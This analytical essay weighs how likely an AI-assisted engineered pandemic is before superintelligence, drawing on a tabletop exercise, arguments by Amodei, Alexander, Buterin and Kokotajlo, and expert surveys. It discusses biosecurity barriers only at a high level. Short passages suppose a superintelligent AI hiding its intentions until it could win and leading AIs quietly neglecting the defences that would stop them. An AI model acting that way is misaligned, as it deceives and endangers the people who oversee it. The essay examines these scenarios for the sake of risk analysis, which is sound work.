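In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, ran a tabletop exercise with the Munich Security Conference. Fourteen senior leaders and experts worked through a fictional pandemic caused by a virus that an extremist group had engineered using biological design tools (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). In the scenario, health authorities first detect the pandemic in July 2026, and about a year later there have been more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

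The participants found the story technically realistic. Several said it was among the kinds of events that worry security professionals "despite their assumed low probability", but the group did not estimate that probability. The organisers needed an attack for the group to discuss, so the attack, its date and its death toll are not forecasts.

The choice of attacker also matters. The fictional group is rich, includes trained microbiologists and virologists, and hopes to survive the pandemic in an isolated compound. It already has both skill and motive, and AI increases the harm it can do, whereas Amodei's loner starts without the skill. Participants thought AI might soon enable less sophisticated groups too, but some argued that obtaining materials and learning practical laboratory skills would remain obstacles.

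The discussion also bears on Kokotajlo's question of whether expertise was ever the bottleneck. Participants recalled the biological weapons programmes of Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda. Severance and colleagues write that these and other groups failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities stopped them first. These are two examples of the kind of group Kokotajlo asked about, fewer than the ten he mentioned, and both programmes ended more than 20 years ago. One participant argued that states typically have the expertise, which weakens Dickson's examples of North Korea, Iran and Russia.

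In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for more safeguards, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that almost all the AI leaders it asked in private named a killer pathogen as their greatest fear. The article itself considered such a pathogen plausible but not likely.

### From "more people could" to "someone will soon"

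If the annual risk stays above some fixed level, however small, a catastrophe will almost certainly happen eventually. That supports Amodei's "sooner or later", but not any particular date. The annual risk would have to be about 21% for a catastrophe to be more likely than not within three years, or about 13% for five years. The three-year figure is more than sixty times the highest annual risk that Greenblatt's estimate implies.

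Even a much more worried group gave an estimate well below that. In a survey reported by Axios, 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities by 2030, assuming efforts to reduce the risk. That is a little under 3% a year if spread evenly over the remaining years. The category covers more than biology, and $100 billion in damage would count even if few people died.

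The risk depends on each person's chance of success as well as on how many people could try. With the ten attempts a year from the earlier example, the annual risk is 0.3% if a novice has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic and AI triples it. If AI raises the chance to one in 50, the annual risk is about 18%. Both results are consistent with the claim that AI lets millions more people make a serious attempt. Righetti makes a related point that tests of AI models can show new abilities while leaving the risk to society unclear.

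Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could use AI to carry out a biological attack may not want to. An attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't match the military fantasies of many violent people. Most unstable loners might also fail to get through the months of work. Research on terrorism supports some of this. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible and reliable, and many predicted high-tech threats are still hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

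Amodei replies that this protection is flimsy. Motives can change without warning, and committed terrorists such as the 11 September 2001 hijackers will put in a lot of time and effort. Even a very rare wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once".

He is right that a rare motive still matters when the harm could be so large. But a motivated attacker can fail, as Aum's biological programme did, so not everyone with the motive would cause a pandemic. Greenblatt gives a better reason not to take reassurance from the small number of past attacks. Heavy media coverage of an early AI-assisted attack could inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States, and raise the number of attempts far above anything in the past. The early attack could also prompt governments to act before a larger one.

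## The views that practical barriers, early warnings or defences will hold

Greenblatt mentioned that an early AI-assisted attack might prompt governments to act before a larger one. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, thinks this will probably happen. Some biosecurity specialists think almost everyone who tries to make a weapon will keep failing at the physical work. Vitalik Buterin thinks a world with very advanced AI could detect and contain an engineered pathogen. These arguments don't depend on one another, and a catastrophe before superintelligence would require the barriers, the warnings and the defences all to fail.

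### Information was never the main obstacle

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agreed and said that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would do the most good for the money. In early 2026, for instance, no US law required DNA suppliers to screen orders.

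*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind this view. An attacker starts with a harmful intention and an idea, then has to make, test and release a live agent. Chatbots mostly help early on, with finding and understanding information. The later steps take trained people, equipment and materials, and an attacker who fails at any of them causes no epidemic. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that linked better access to information with success at these later steps.

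An attack requires several steps, and the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of getting through each one. This limits how much help with any single step can raise the overall chance. Suppose a novice with only web search has an even chance of finding and understanding the right information. Flawless advice on that step could at most double the overall chance of success, for example from one in a million to two in a million. But the case that practical barriers will hold is weaker if AI helps somewhat at every step. A model that raised the chance of success by half at each of five steps would raise the overall chance about 7.6 times.

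The argument has held up better than the paper's assessment that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems now match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, though the barriers to production remain and the effect on actual risk is very uncertain.

Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity* and concluded that biological weapons are bad weapons, which is another reason for calm. They are hard to aim, as Amodei granted. Attackers also can't control the timing of a virus's spread, and vaccinating their own side beforehand would give the plan away. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so Olvera doubts that it has yet changed which weapon an attacker would pick. This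 argument applies much better to attackers who want territory or publicity than to the rare mass killer Amodei worries about.

Specialists also disagree widely about how high the barriers are. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 academics, and thought that including the private sector might multiply that by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70 people. They differed mainly over how hard one technical step is and whether anyone would notice the work. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer based on the AI tools of autumn 2023, Batalis concluded that even non-experts could already cause biological harm without AI. However, "harm" there includes much that is far less severe than a pandemic.

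How much AI could raise the risk depends on which of these estimates is right. If 20,000 people can already do the work, a model that enables 5,000 more raises the number by a quarter, but if only 50 can, it raises the number a hundredfold. Higher barriers therefore mean a lower present risk but leave AI more room to increase it. Batalis adds that a chatbot might draw in new attackers by making the task look easier, even if it doesn't really help them.

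The strongest objection to the practical-barriers view comes from scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that the term "tacit knowledge", meaning practical skill learned by doing, covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Beginners can learn routine laboratory technique in weeks, while the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the routine skills, so inexperience is an unreliable barrier.

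AI may also be able to supply some of the expert judgement. Jasper Götting, another SecureBio researcher, suggested to Transformer that experts call such knowledge tacit because people need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and keep them in mind. A language model can keep them in mind without that experience. In a 2025 laboratory trial, AI gave novices no significant help. However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given wrong advice, a fault that better models can correct.

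Manheim said he wasn't sure how far away a custom-made pandemic pathogen was, and that this uncertainty was very worrying. His advice, like Batalis's, is mainly about where to put effort, and someone who expects a catastrophe could follow all of it. Closing the basic gaps would help more than restricting AI, but it offers no protection if governments don't do it.

### A small attack before a large one

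Alexander argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, as it did after 11 September 2001 and COVID-19. He concluded that people who worry about AI should save their political influence for dangers where the first visible harm would come too late for a response to help. He includes an AI takeover among these dangers, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win, but not terrorism with open-weight models.

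Alexander's reason is that most bioterrorists are very incompetent. The non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia have a median death toll of zero. He argues that AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that, for example, someone's anthrax letters kill two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban the models. He doesn't believe it would do nothing while attackers wiped out whole towns.

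Alexander thinks the best counter-argument is that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may try anything between the two levels. In a simple model where attempts come independently at an average rate of *r* per year and the gap between the levels lasts *t* years, the chance of no attempt in the gap is e^(−*rt*). With an average of one attempt every two years and a gap of one year, that chance is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, so the world would probably get no warning. The inputs here and in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

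| Attempts per year | Gap between the two levels | Chance of no attempt in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 61% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 years | 11% |
| 2 | 1 year | 14% |

A one-year gap would be very short. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, so effectiveness would have to double roughly every six weeks. If it doubled every six months, the gap would last about four and a half years and the chance of no warning would fall to 11%.

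Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If the rate rose to two a year, the chance of no warning in a one-year gap would be 14%. Even if the rate didn't rise, he thinks AI-enabled hacking would alarm people enough to serve as a warning.

Rare attempts also delay the catastrophe. Suppose superintelligence arrives one year after AI reaches the higher level. At 0.5 attempts a year, the chance of no attempt in the gap year and at least one in the next is 0.61 × 0.39, or about 24%. This chance can't exceed 25% at any constant rate, because frequent attempts give warning and very rare ones may not come before superintelligence. The chance of a catastrophe without warning is lower still, because an attempt could fail.

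A bigger problem for Alexander's view is that deaths may not rise smoothly with the attacker's ability. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so a more capable attacker kills somewhat more people. With a contagious disease, if each patient infects 0.9 other people on average, an outbreak that starts with one case ends after about ten cases. If each infects 1.1, in the simplest epidemic model the disease infects about 18% of the population unless people respond. A small improvement in the attacker's ability could therefore turn an outbreak that hardly anyone noticed into a pandemic, with no medium-sized outbreak first to serve as a warning.

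The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Investigators would need to discover that AI had helped, and a ban can't remove the copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If effective measures take six months to put in place, only an attempt in the first six months of a one-year gap would give enough warning, and there is a 78% chance that none occurs in that time.

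### Hacking as the first alarm

Events in 2026 partly tested Alexander's idea that hacking would get people's attention. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, which gave selected companies and government agencies time to repair their systems. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio considers this a success, but one that depended on a single company choosing to act responsibly.

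About two months later Anthropic released a related model, Fable, to the public, and officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model worldwide. The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the suspension lasted more than two weeks. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the department lifted its restrictions at the end of June after a review. The department can reimpose them. In August, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working confidentially on safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the government's strategy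 as "ad-hoc".

The government reacted quickly, and a model's capabilities were enough to alarm it without a disaster, which supports Alexander's view. But it acted against one American company's closed model and reversed itself within weeks. It did not impose the ban on open-weight models that he predicts after a small attack. He reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter in July supporting such models. An attack that killed people might overcome the companies' opposition to a ban, but the Fable episode gives little evidence that it would.

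SecureBio expects officials to find an AI with dangerous biological abilities harder to handle than one with dangerous cyber abilities. An AI can carry out a cyberattack entirely inside computers, but causing biological harm takes physical work. The danger would therefore grow gradually, and officials might disagree about what counts as dangerous. SecureBio wants the government to prepare by standardising tests, encouraging developers to let independent evaluators run them, and keeping advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. Developers that submitted their models for testing and fixed the problems found would get some protection from lawsuits.

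SecureBio makes tests of this kind, so it has an interest in their wider use. A reader of its post asked how a higher score would show that a non-expert had become more dangerous in a real laboratory. This is a serious difficulty, because officials are unlikely to delay a popular product over a score that they don't believe reflects real danger.

Raj Panjabi (2026) wants governments to agree in advance on what should trigger an alarm. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi recalls a night in 2023 when news came that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi said to wait, because the team had already chosen sustained spread between people as its trigger. Data from nearby emergency rooms then showed no unusual rise in cases.

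For AI, Panjabi would watch for three things:

- evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to get past experimental problems that used to require an expert
- an order for a dangerous AI-designed sequence, or its use in an automated laboratory
- proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires

Each of these triggers can be met before anyone dies, which is a clear advantage over waiting for a small attack. Panjabi pairs them with three actions that are less convincing: independent testing before release, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider DNA screening. The first two mostly detect that a trigger has been met, so they would have to be in place already. Panjabi doesn't specify what a government should do with a model once it has met a trigger. Panjabi agrees with Bill Gates that AI crossed a threshold in biology in 2026,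 and says that "nothing followed" because nobody had decided in advance what should happen.

### Filtered air, fast tests and who would install them

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that the scenario gives the new technology to only one side. In its race ending, AI has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people are still defenceless against a virus in 2030. He argues that a world capable of those cures could also protect people from the virus. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, he says, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

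The defences he has in mind are mostly extensions of existing technology. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light would clean indoor air. Sensors would alert people within hours of infection, and other monitoring would detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment, so a pathogen could not spread unnoticed. New ways of strengthening the immune system would be safer, more effective and easier to make locally than the COVID-19 vaccines.

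Buterin roughly estimates that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warning to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, near the top of the 10 to 20 he gives for the whole package. He says this would stop even measles. A measles patient infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so a factor of 18 would be just about enough to stop it, but a factor of 10 would not. Most airborne diseases are much less contagious. But these figures apply only if nearly everyone has the protection. If half of all transmission happens in places without clean air, cutting transmission by a factor of 4 everywhere else reduces the total by a factor of only 1.6.

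Buterin thinks such an attack would harm humanity, but he hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. This would work only if the AI didn't control the local authorities that run the defences, couldn't hack them all at once, and couldn't persuade people that they don't need defending. He calls his arguments speculative and says they become stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

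Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack, but doubts that such a company would exist. He imagines the leading AI companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, so that the same AIs would build the sensors and filters and plan the attack. Those AIs could fund many impressive defence projects while quietly neglecting the few that would stop them.

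Kokotajlo also fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose. The researcher Tom Davidson answered that six months shouldn't matter much when physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the lead and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he thinks making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. He conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story.

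Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, made a more general objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's post, before he had read Buterin's essay. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead of destructive AI, nobody had already built one that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. He added that even COVID-19 had not led to a shutdown of gain-of-function research (which gives pathogens new and sometimes more dangerous abilities), let alone to massive investment in defences.

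This exchange is about an attack by a superintelligent AI. Kokotajlo's main reply is weak when the attackers are humans in the years before superintelligence, because terrorists don't run the companies that would build the defences and can't sabotage those defences from within. Filters work no matter who released the pathogen, and a small group is much less able than a superintelligence to find a way around them. Governments can also go after human attackers, which fits Kokotajlo's remark that society deals with murder by hunting down murderers, not by giving everyone body armour.

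But other parts of Buterin's case are weaker against human attackers. He relies on the manufacturing power of a world that already has superintelligence, which would not be available in the period before it. He admits that many of his measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. Deterrence is also less reliable against a group that expects to die with its victims, because it may not mind if its attack only partly succeeds, though deterrence could work better on states and on groups that hope to survive. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a strategy for the United States, applies the idea to human threats and adds attribution, or establishing who was responsible, as a further deterrent.

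Buterin's views on open models are also harder to defend when the feared attacker is a terrorist group rather than a superintelligence built by one company. He wants many actors to have strong AI so that no single system can overpower the rest, and he warns that opposing open-weight models could leave the world more exposed. Kokotajlo agreed with that warning. Spreading AI widely mostly helps the defenders against one company's superintelligence, but terrorists can use open models too, and they can start long before anyone has refitted a city's ventilation.

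Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to human attackers, because it is about whether people will build defences at all. The recent American record mostly supports him. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Transformer. By August 2026 it was reviving biosecurity work amid fears of AI-enabled attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. This is some evidence that fear of AI can get defences funded before an attack, though part of the work repaired earlier cuts.

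AI may speed up some of the defensive work too. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina expects it to help scientists analyse a new virus, develop a vaccine or treatment sooner and produce it faster. She also thinks dangerous biology will need physical work for the foreseeable future. Defence will need it too, because even if AI designed a vaccine in days, people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease was spreading.

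## What surveyed experts and forecasters predict

Kokotajlo gave no probability for an engineered pandemic before superintelligence, and Amodei described the risk only as serious. Surveys collect numerical estimates. The 0.3% and 1.5% figures given earlier come from the best-known survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025.

### The 2025 survey

The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME (2025). The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

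Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute counts laboratory accidents as human-caused, so the estimates cover accidents as well as attacks. Participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios, each stating a level of skill that AI had reached by early 2026, and for scenarios with added safeguards. The last column of the table shows the three-year equivalent of each annual figure.

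| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| No particular AI result | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 3.7% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% | 1.2% |

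The Forecasting Research Institute reported similar results for the superforecasters and summarized both groups' answers as a two- to fivefold increase in risk. In Righetti's model, which covers only lone attackers, the rise is comparable, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year.

The first row is an overall forecast for 2028, so it already includes the AI progress each expert thought likely by then.

In the last row, the safeguards remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added, which lowers the forecast to 0.4%. That forecast assumes a demanding set of policies that governments have not adopted. Governments would require the most advanced models to have closed weights, developers would protect those models against jailbreaks, and major economies would make DNA suppliers screen both customers and orders.

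Even the highest figure in the table implies a 95% chance of no such epidemic in three years, so the median expert could expect none, as *AI 2027* does. A government could still see a 4.4% risk over that period as a reason to spend a great deal on prevention.

### Is 1.5% the current estimate?

Most participants expected AI to reach the skills the survey asked about between 2030 and 2040. The median forecast for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

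TIME reported the survey under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline presents a conditional forecast as a current one, which is right only if the forecasters have learned nothing else since they answered that would change their estimates.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI able to pass the test could also give beginners real help in a laboratory. The forecaster puts the annual risk at 2.3% if it can and 0.3% if it can't, which averages out at 1.5%. AI then passes the test, but an experiment finds no sign that it helps beginners, so the forecaster lowers the 60% to 20%, and the risk estimate falls to 0.7%. The two estimates are consistent, because the forecaster made the first without knowing the experiment's result.

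The mistake about dates also makes the 1.5% estimate less reliable. People who didn't expect AI to pass the test until the 2030s may have thought it required a much more capable model than o3. AI may have passed early because it advanced faster than they expected, or because the test was easier than they had assumed. Only faster progress would support a higher risk estimate, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

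The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a newer survey. In August 2025 the non-profit Active Site approached the institute about its laboratory trial of whether language models help novices. The institute then asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results and the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

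The second panel's median was 0.3%. By then o3's VCT result had been public for months, so if forecasters in general had moved to 1.5%, the median should have reflected it. The comparison is imperfect because the second panel had a larger share of superforecasters, and some of its members may not have known about the VCT result. Still, its median is better evidence of what informed people thought in late 2025 than a conditional answer from the previous winter.

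The panel then learned that the trial had found no significant benefit from language models. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Of the 65 people who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the panel how its estimates would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models had different results. If 25% of novices succeeded at the laboratory work with AI and only 5% without it, the median risk would be 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%, slightly lower than the first panel's estimate based on a test score.

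These forecasters also thought such results were a long way off. Their median prediction for the AI group was a 7% success rate in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Their position is similar to that of the first panel, which attached a high risk to something it didn't expect for years but that then happened almost at once.

The 1.5% estimate is therefore out of date, and the 0.2% estimate is becoming so. The people who gave the 0.2% estimate had just seen models from summer 2025 fail to help novices, and models have improved a great deal since. If a trial showed newer models clearly helping novices, 0.7% to 1.3% would be the more relevant range.

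### Which forecasters to trust

Superforecasters predicted the trial's results most accurately. Their median predictions were success rates of 8% without AI and 16% with it, while the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists predicted 30% and 40%, although they knew the work best. The groups were small, and these differences could be due to chance. The 15 most accurate respondents, ten of them superforecasters, also estimated a lower outbreak risk, 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards.

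Superforecasters have done worse on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests, which suggests that their risk estimates are too low. However, in the only trial that has checked, they generally overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory, which suggests that their estimates are too high. People who argue that experts must be underestimating the danger because they were wrong about the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) make the mistake of correcting for only the first error.

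### Why 272 AI experts gave much higher odds

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) got far higher numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants were specialists in AI and its risks, and the three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

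The experts gave a 21% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. They gave a 12% chance, the figure Axios reported, if there were practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. For comparison, an annual risk of 0.3% comes to 1.5% over five years, and one of 1.5% comes to about 7%.

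Part of the gap is due to the question's definitions. The category includes cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and explosives as well as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, ten times the institute's threshold, but it could also mean $100 billion in losses, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent or a global loss of privacy.

The respondents were different too. Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so at most 84 people rated weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers, and perhaps most worried about their own specialty. They also note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

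The answer format probably raised the estimates further. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, which made it awkward to give the worst level a fraction of a point, such as 0.3. Even with efforts to reduce the risks, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and software that works less well for some groups of people. It is hard to believe that so many unrelated problems each have at least a 5% chance of causing a global disaster within five years.

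The study also reports means, while the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is, and a mean gives the most worried experts more influence than a median does. In a hypothetical case where 60 of the 84 experts said 5% and the other 24 said 61%, the mean would be 21% and the median 5%. Using the mean may be right for someone weighing expected losses, but it makes the two surveys look further apart than they are.

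A third survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), helps to show how much of the gap comes from wording. It reports answers that a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031.

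That estimate is lower than the Delphi study's 21%, although this question's threshold is much easier to meet in most respects. Fifty deaths are enough, and the cause can be an accident in a power grid as well as an attack. The Delphi study also counted harms that this question leaves out, such as the loss of democracy, and multiplying medians is a rough method. But the Delphi question's broad wording can hardly explain the whole difference, and a good part of it must come from who was asked and how they answered.

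Panel members most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by a second group of causes that included deliberate human use of AI as a weapon. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These estimates include harm from AI systems acting on their own, and their threshold of about 800 million deaths is far above the 10 million at the top of Righetti's range.

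### Forecasting platforms

Public forecasting sites keep questions open for years and let users update their answers at any time. Three of these questions are relevant to engineered epidemics, though none covers the same event as the surveys.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) covers the period to 1 January 2030. The crowd's forecast was 7% in late November 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. Spread over the remaining four years, this is a little under 2% a year. It offers only limited support for the 1.5%, because the question also covers accidents and outbreaks among animals and plants. One user of the site pointed out that a newly announced plant disease might count, since genetically modified crops could help a disease to spread. The question is also too narrow in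 one respect, because it excludes an attack with an unmodified natural pathogen.

As of October 2025, 160 people on Metaculus, another forecasting site, put the chance of a "yes" at 25% on the question *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019), which doesn't require any deaths. Someone could consistently give 25% here and 0.3% a year for a major epidemic if they expected most attacks to fail or die out quickly. If they are right, the world may well see the sort of small attack that Alexander is counting on as a warning.

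The third question comes closest to covering the interval before superintelligence. Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic have infected* (2024) concerns an engineered pandemic that infects one billion people at any time up to five years after AGI. The crowd's forecast was 5% in August 2025, with a range of 1% to 10%, and 3% two months later. Only 54 people had answered. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows AGI within about a year. On that timeline, most of the five years after AGI would come after superintelligence, so the chance of such a pandemic before superintelligence would be lower than the forecast. A pandemic doesn't have to be deadly or involve AI to count.

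### How much a survey can show about a rare event

The Forecasting Research Institute invited about 1,500 experts to its 2025 survey and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Only 46 of them (3%) finished. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that such a small fraction is weak evidence of the field's views. Any bias is probably towards concern, since people who think the danger is imaginary have little reason to spend that long estimating it. But nobody has measured the bias, and busy laboratory scientists may have declined whatever they believed.

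The same post describes an odd result from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology estimated the risk from engineered pathogens by 2100. Their final figures were 0.8% for a catastrophic pandemic and 1% for human extinction, but extinction is a kind of catastrophe, so it can't be more likely. Group figures can be inconsistent even if each member's estimates are consistent, for instance when different people answer the two questions. So a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point in a small panel can be meaningless.

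A larger panel reduces that problem but not the underlying disagreement. Among the 77 forecasters that Parry and colleagues first surveyed, a quarter put the 2028 risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. The median was 0.3%, but most of them did not agree on that figure. The range became much narrower in the second round, after participants had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something from these, or they may have moved towards the group, as people tend to do when they are unsure.

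One commenter on the forum post suggested asking virologists about particular steps instead, such as how well DNA screening works or whether a beginner can perform key techniques. Virologists know more about these than about terrorists' intentions, and researchers can check some of the answers. The Active Site trial tested one step within months, and its result surprised most people who had made a forecast.

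## When AI systems reach dangerous levels of biological skill

Most of the survey estimates depended on what AI would be able to do, and AI matched virologists on a test years earlier than the respondents expected. Few forecasters have tried to predict when AI will reach each stage of biological skill. The 2025 LessWrong post *AI and Biological Risk*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, does so for four levels of help from AI.

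The post separates basic from advanced support. Basic support is help with tasks that need no advanced research, mostly obtaining and using a known agent. Advanced support is help with the research needed to develop a new agent.

| Level of help | Median date | Main reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, for experts | Already passed by mid-2025 | Models beat most virologists at troubleshooting, and OpenAI said that o3 could help experts plan |
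| Basic, for novices | Late 2025 | OpenAI said its models were close, and Anthropic couldn't rule it out |
| Advanced, for experts | Late 2026 | Extrapolation from software tasks |
| Advanced, for novices | Early 2028 | Shortly before the author's median date for AGI |

The first two dates rest on tests of biological knowledge, the third on progress in programming, and the fourth on a general forecast of AI, so the later dates are much less certain. The author argues that known pathogens would almost certainly not start a pandemic, so an attacker would need large quantities to kill 100,000 people. If that is right, the later dates matter more. Basic support might be enough if someone published how to make a new pandemic agent, but the author knew of no such publication.

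The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have been more worried about basic support from AI. Its highest median estimates were for a scenario in which AI drew up plausible attack plans, helped non-experts obtain materials and enabled 10% of them to make influenza virus. In that case, experts put the annual risk at 2.3% and superforecasters put it at 3%, or about 7% and 9% over three years.

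### What the virology test can show

The main evidence for the first date is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio designed. Its multiple-choice questions, some with images, are about problems in complex virology experiments. The answers often aren't in textbooks, because virologists tend to learn them from their own failures and from colleagues.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to each one's specialty. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

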